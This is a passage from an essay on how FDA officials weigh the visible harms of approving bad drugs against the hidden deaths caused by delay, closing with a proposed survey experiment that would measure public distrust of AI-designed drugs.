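FDA reviewers can't be sued for a bad decision, but Congress and the press can ruin their careers. Deaths from delay rarely lead to a hearing. In 1976 the agency approved a swine flu vaccine that temporarily paralysed a small number of people. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, recalls in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* that the blame was public and immediate, and says officials learned to avoid such mistakes whatever the consequences.

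In *If you're involved in drug development*, a blog post from August 2023, Seliger offered himself as a mascot for reform, so that his death might represent the many that nobody sees. He also thought doctors judged risk differently from officials: "There's nothing like watching people die to alter your risk tolerance."

Officials who respond to visible suffering will be too strict about drugs with dramatic side effects and too lenient about useless drugs with devoted supporters. Families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy are easy to film, and they pressed hard for drugs that have still not shown a clear benefit. The victims of a drug that doesn't work are nearly invisible, like the women who took Makena to prevent preterm birth and still gave birth early.

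Defenders of caution reply that fear of scandal is partly reasonable, because a scandal also damages trust in other medicines. Gieringer credited drugs with preventing 100,000 to 204,000 US deaths a year by the late 1970s. If a scandal led patients to take 1% fewer of those drugs for a year, and deaths rose in proportion, another 1,000 to 2,000 people would die, which could be more than the bad drug killed through its side effects.

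Pearce answers that people lose trust when someone deceives them, and much less when an openly disclosed risk goes wrong, and points out that trust fell during the pandemic under the current strict system. That decline had too many causes to settle the matter, and nobody in this dispute has measured how many people stop taking good medicines after a scandal. The worry about losing trust is most serious for a vaccine, which works only if millions of healthy people agree to take it, and matters little for a last-resort drug given to a few hundred dying patients who know it is unproven.

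### Polls about the pace of AI

Americans are wary of AI in general, and far more of them tell pollsters that it is developing too fast than too slowly.

Regulators can't infer how long to test an AI-designed drug from surveys about whether AI companies should slow down. Respondents may be thinking of jobs, chatbots or weapons, and they aren't asked about people who might die waiting. Someone could want AI companies to slow down and still want faster FDA reviews without contradicting themselves.

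A discrete-choice experiment could separate people's distrust of AI from how they weigh delay against the risk of a bad drug. It would offer pairs of drugs with identical evidence, one designed by an AI system and one by chemists, and vary the wait for each. Any extra months of testing people wanted for the AI-designed drug would measure their distrust, and the rest of their answers would show how they weigh the two errors.
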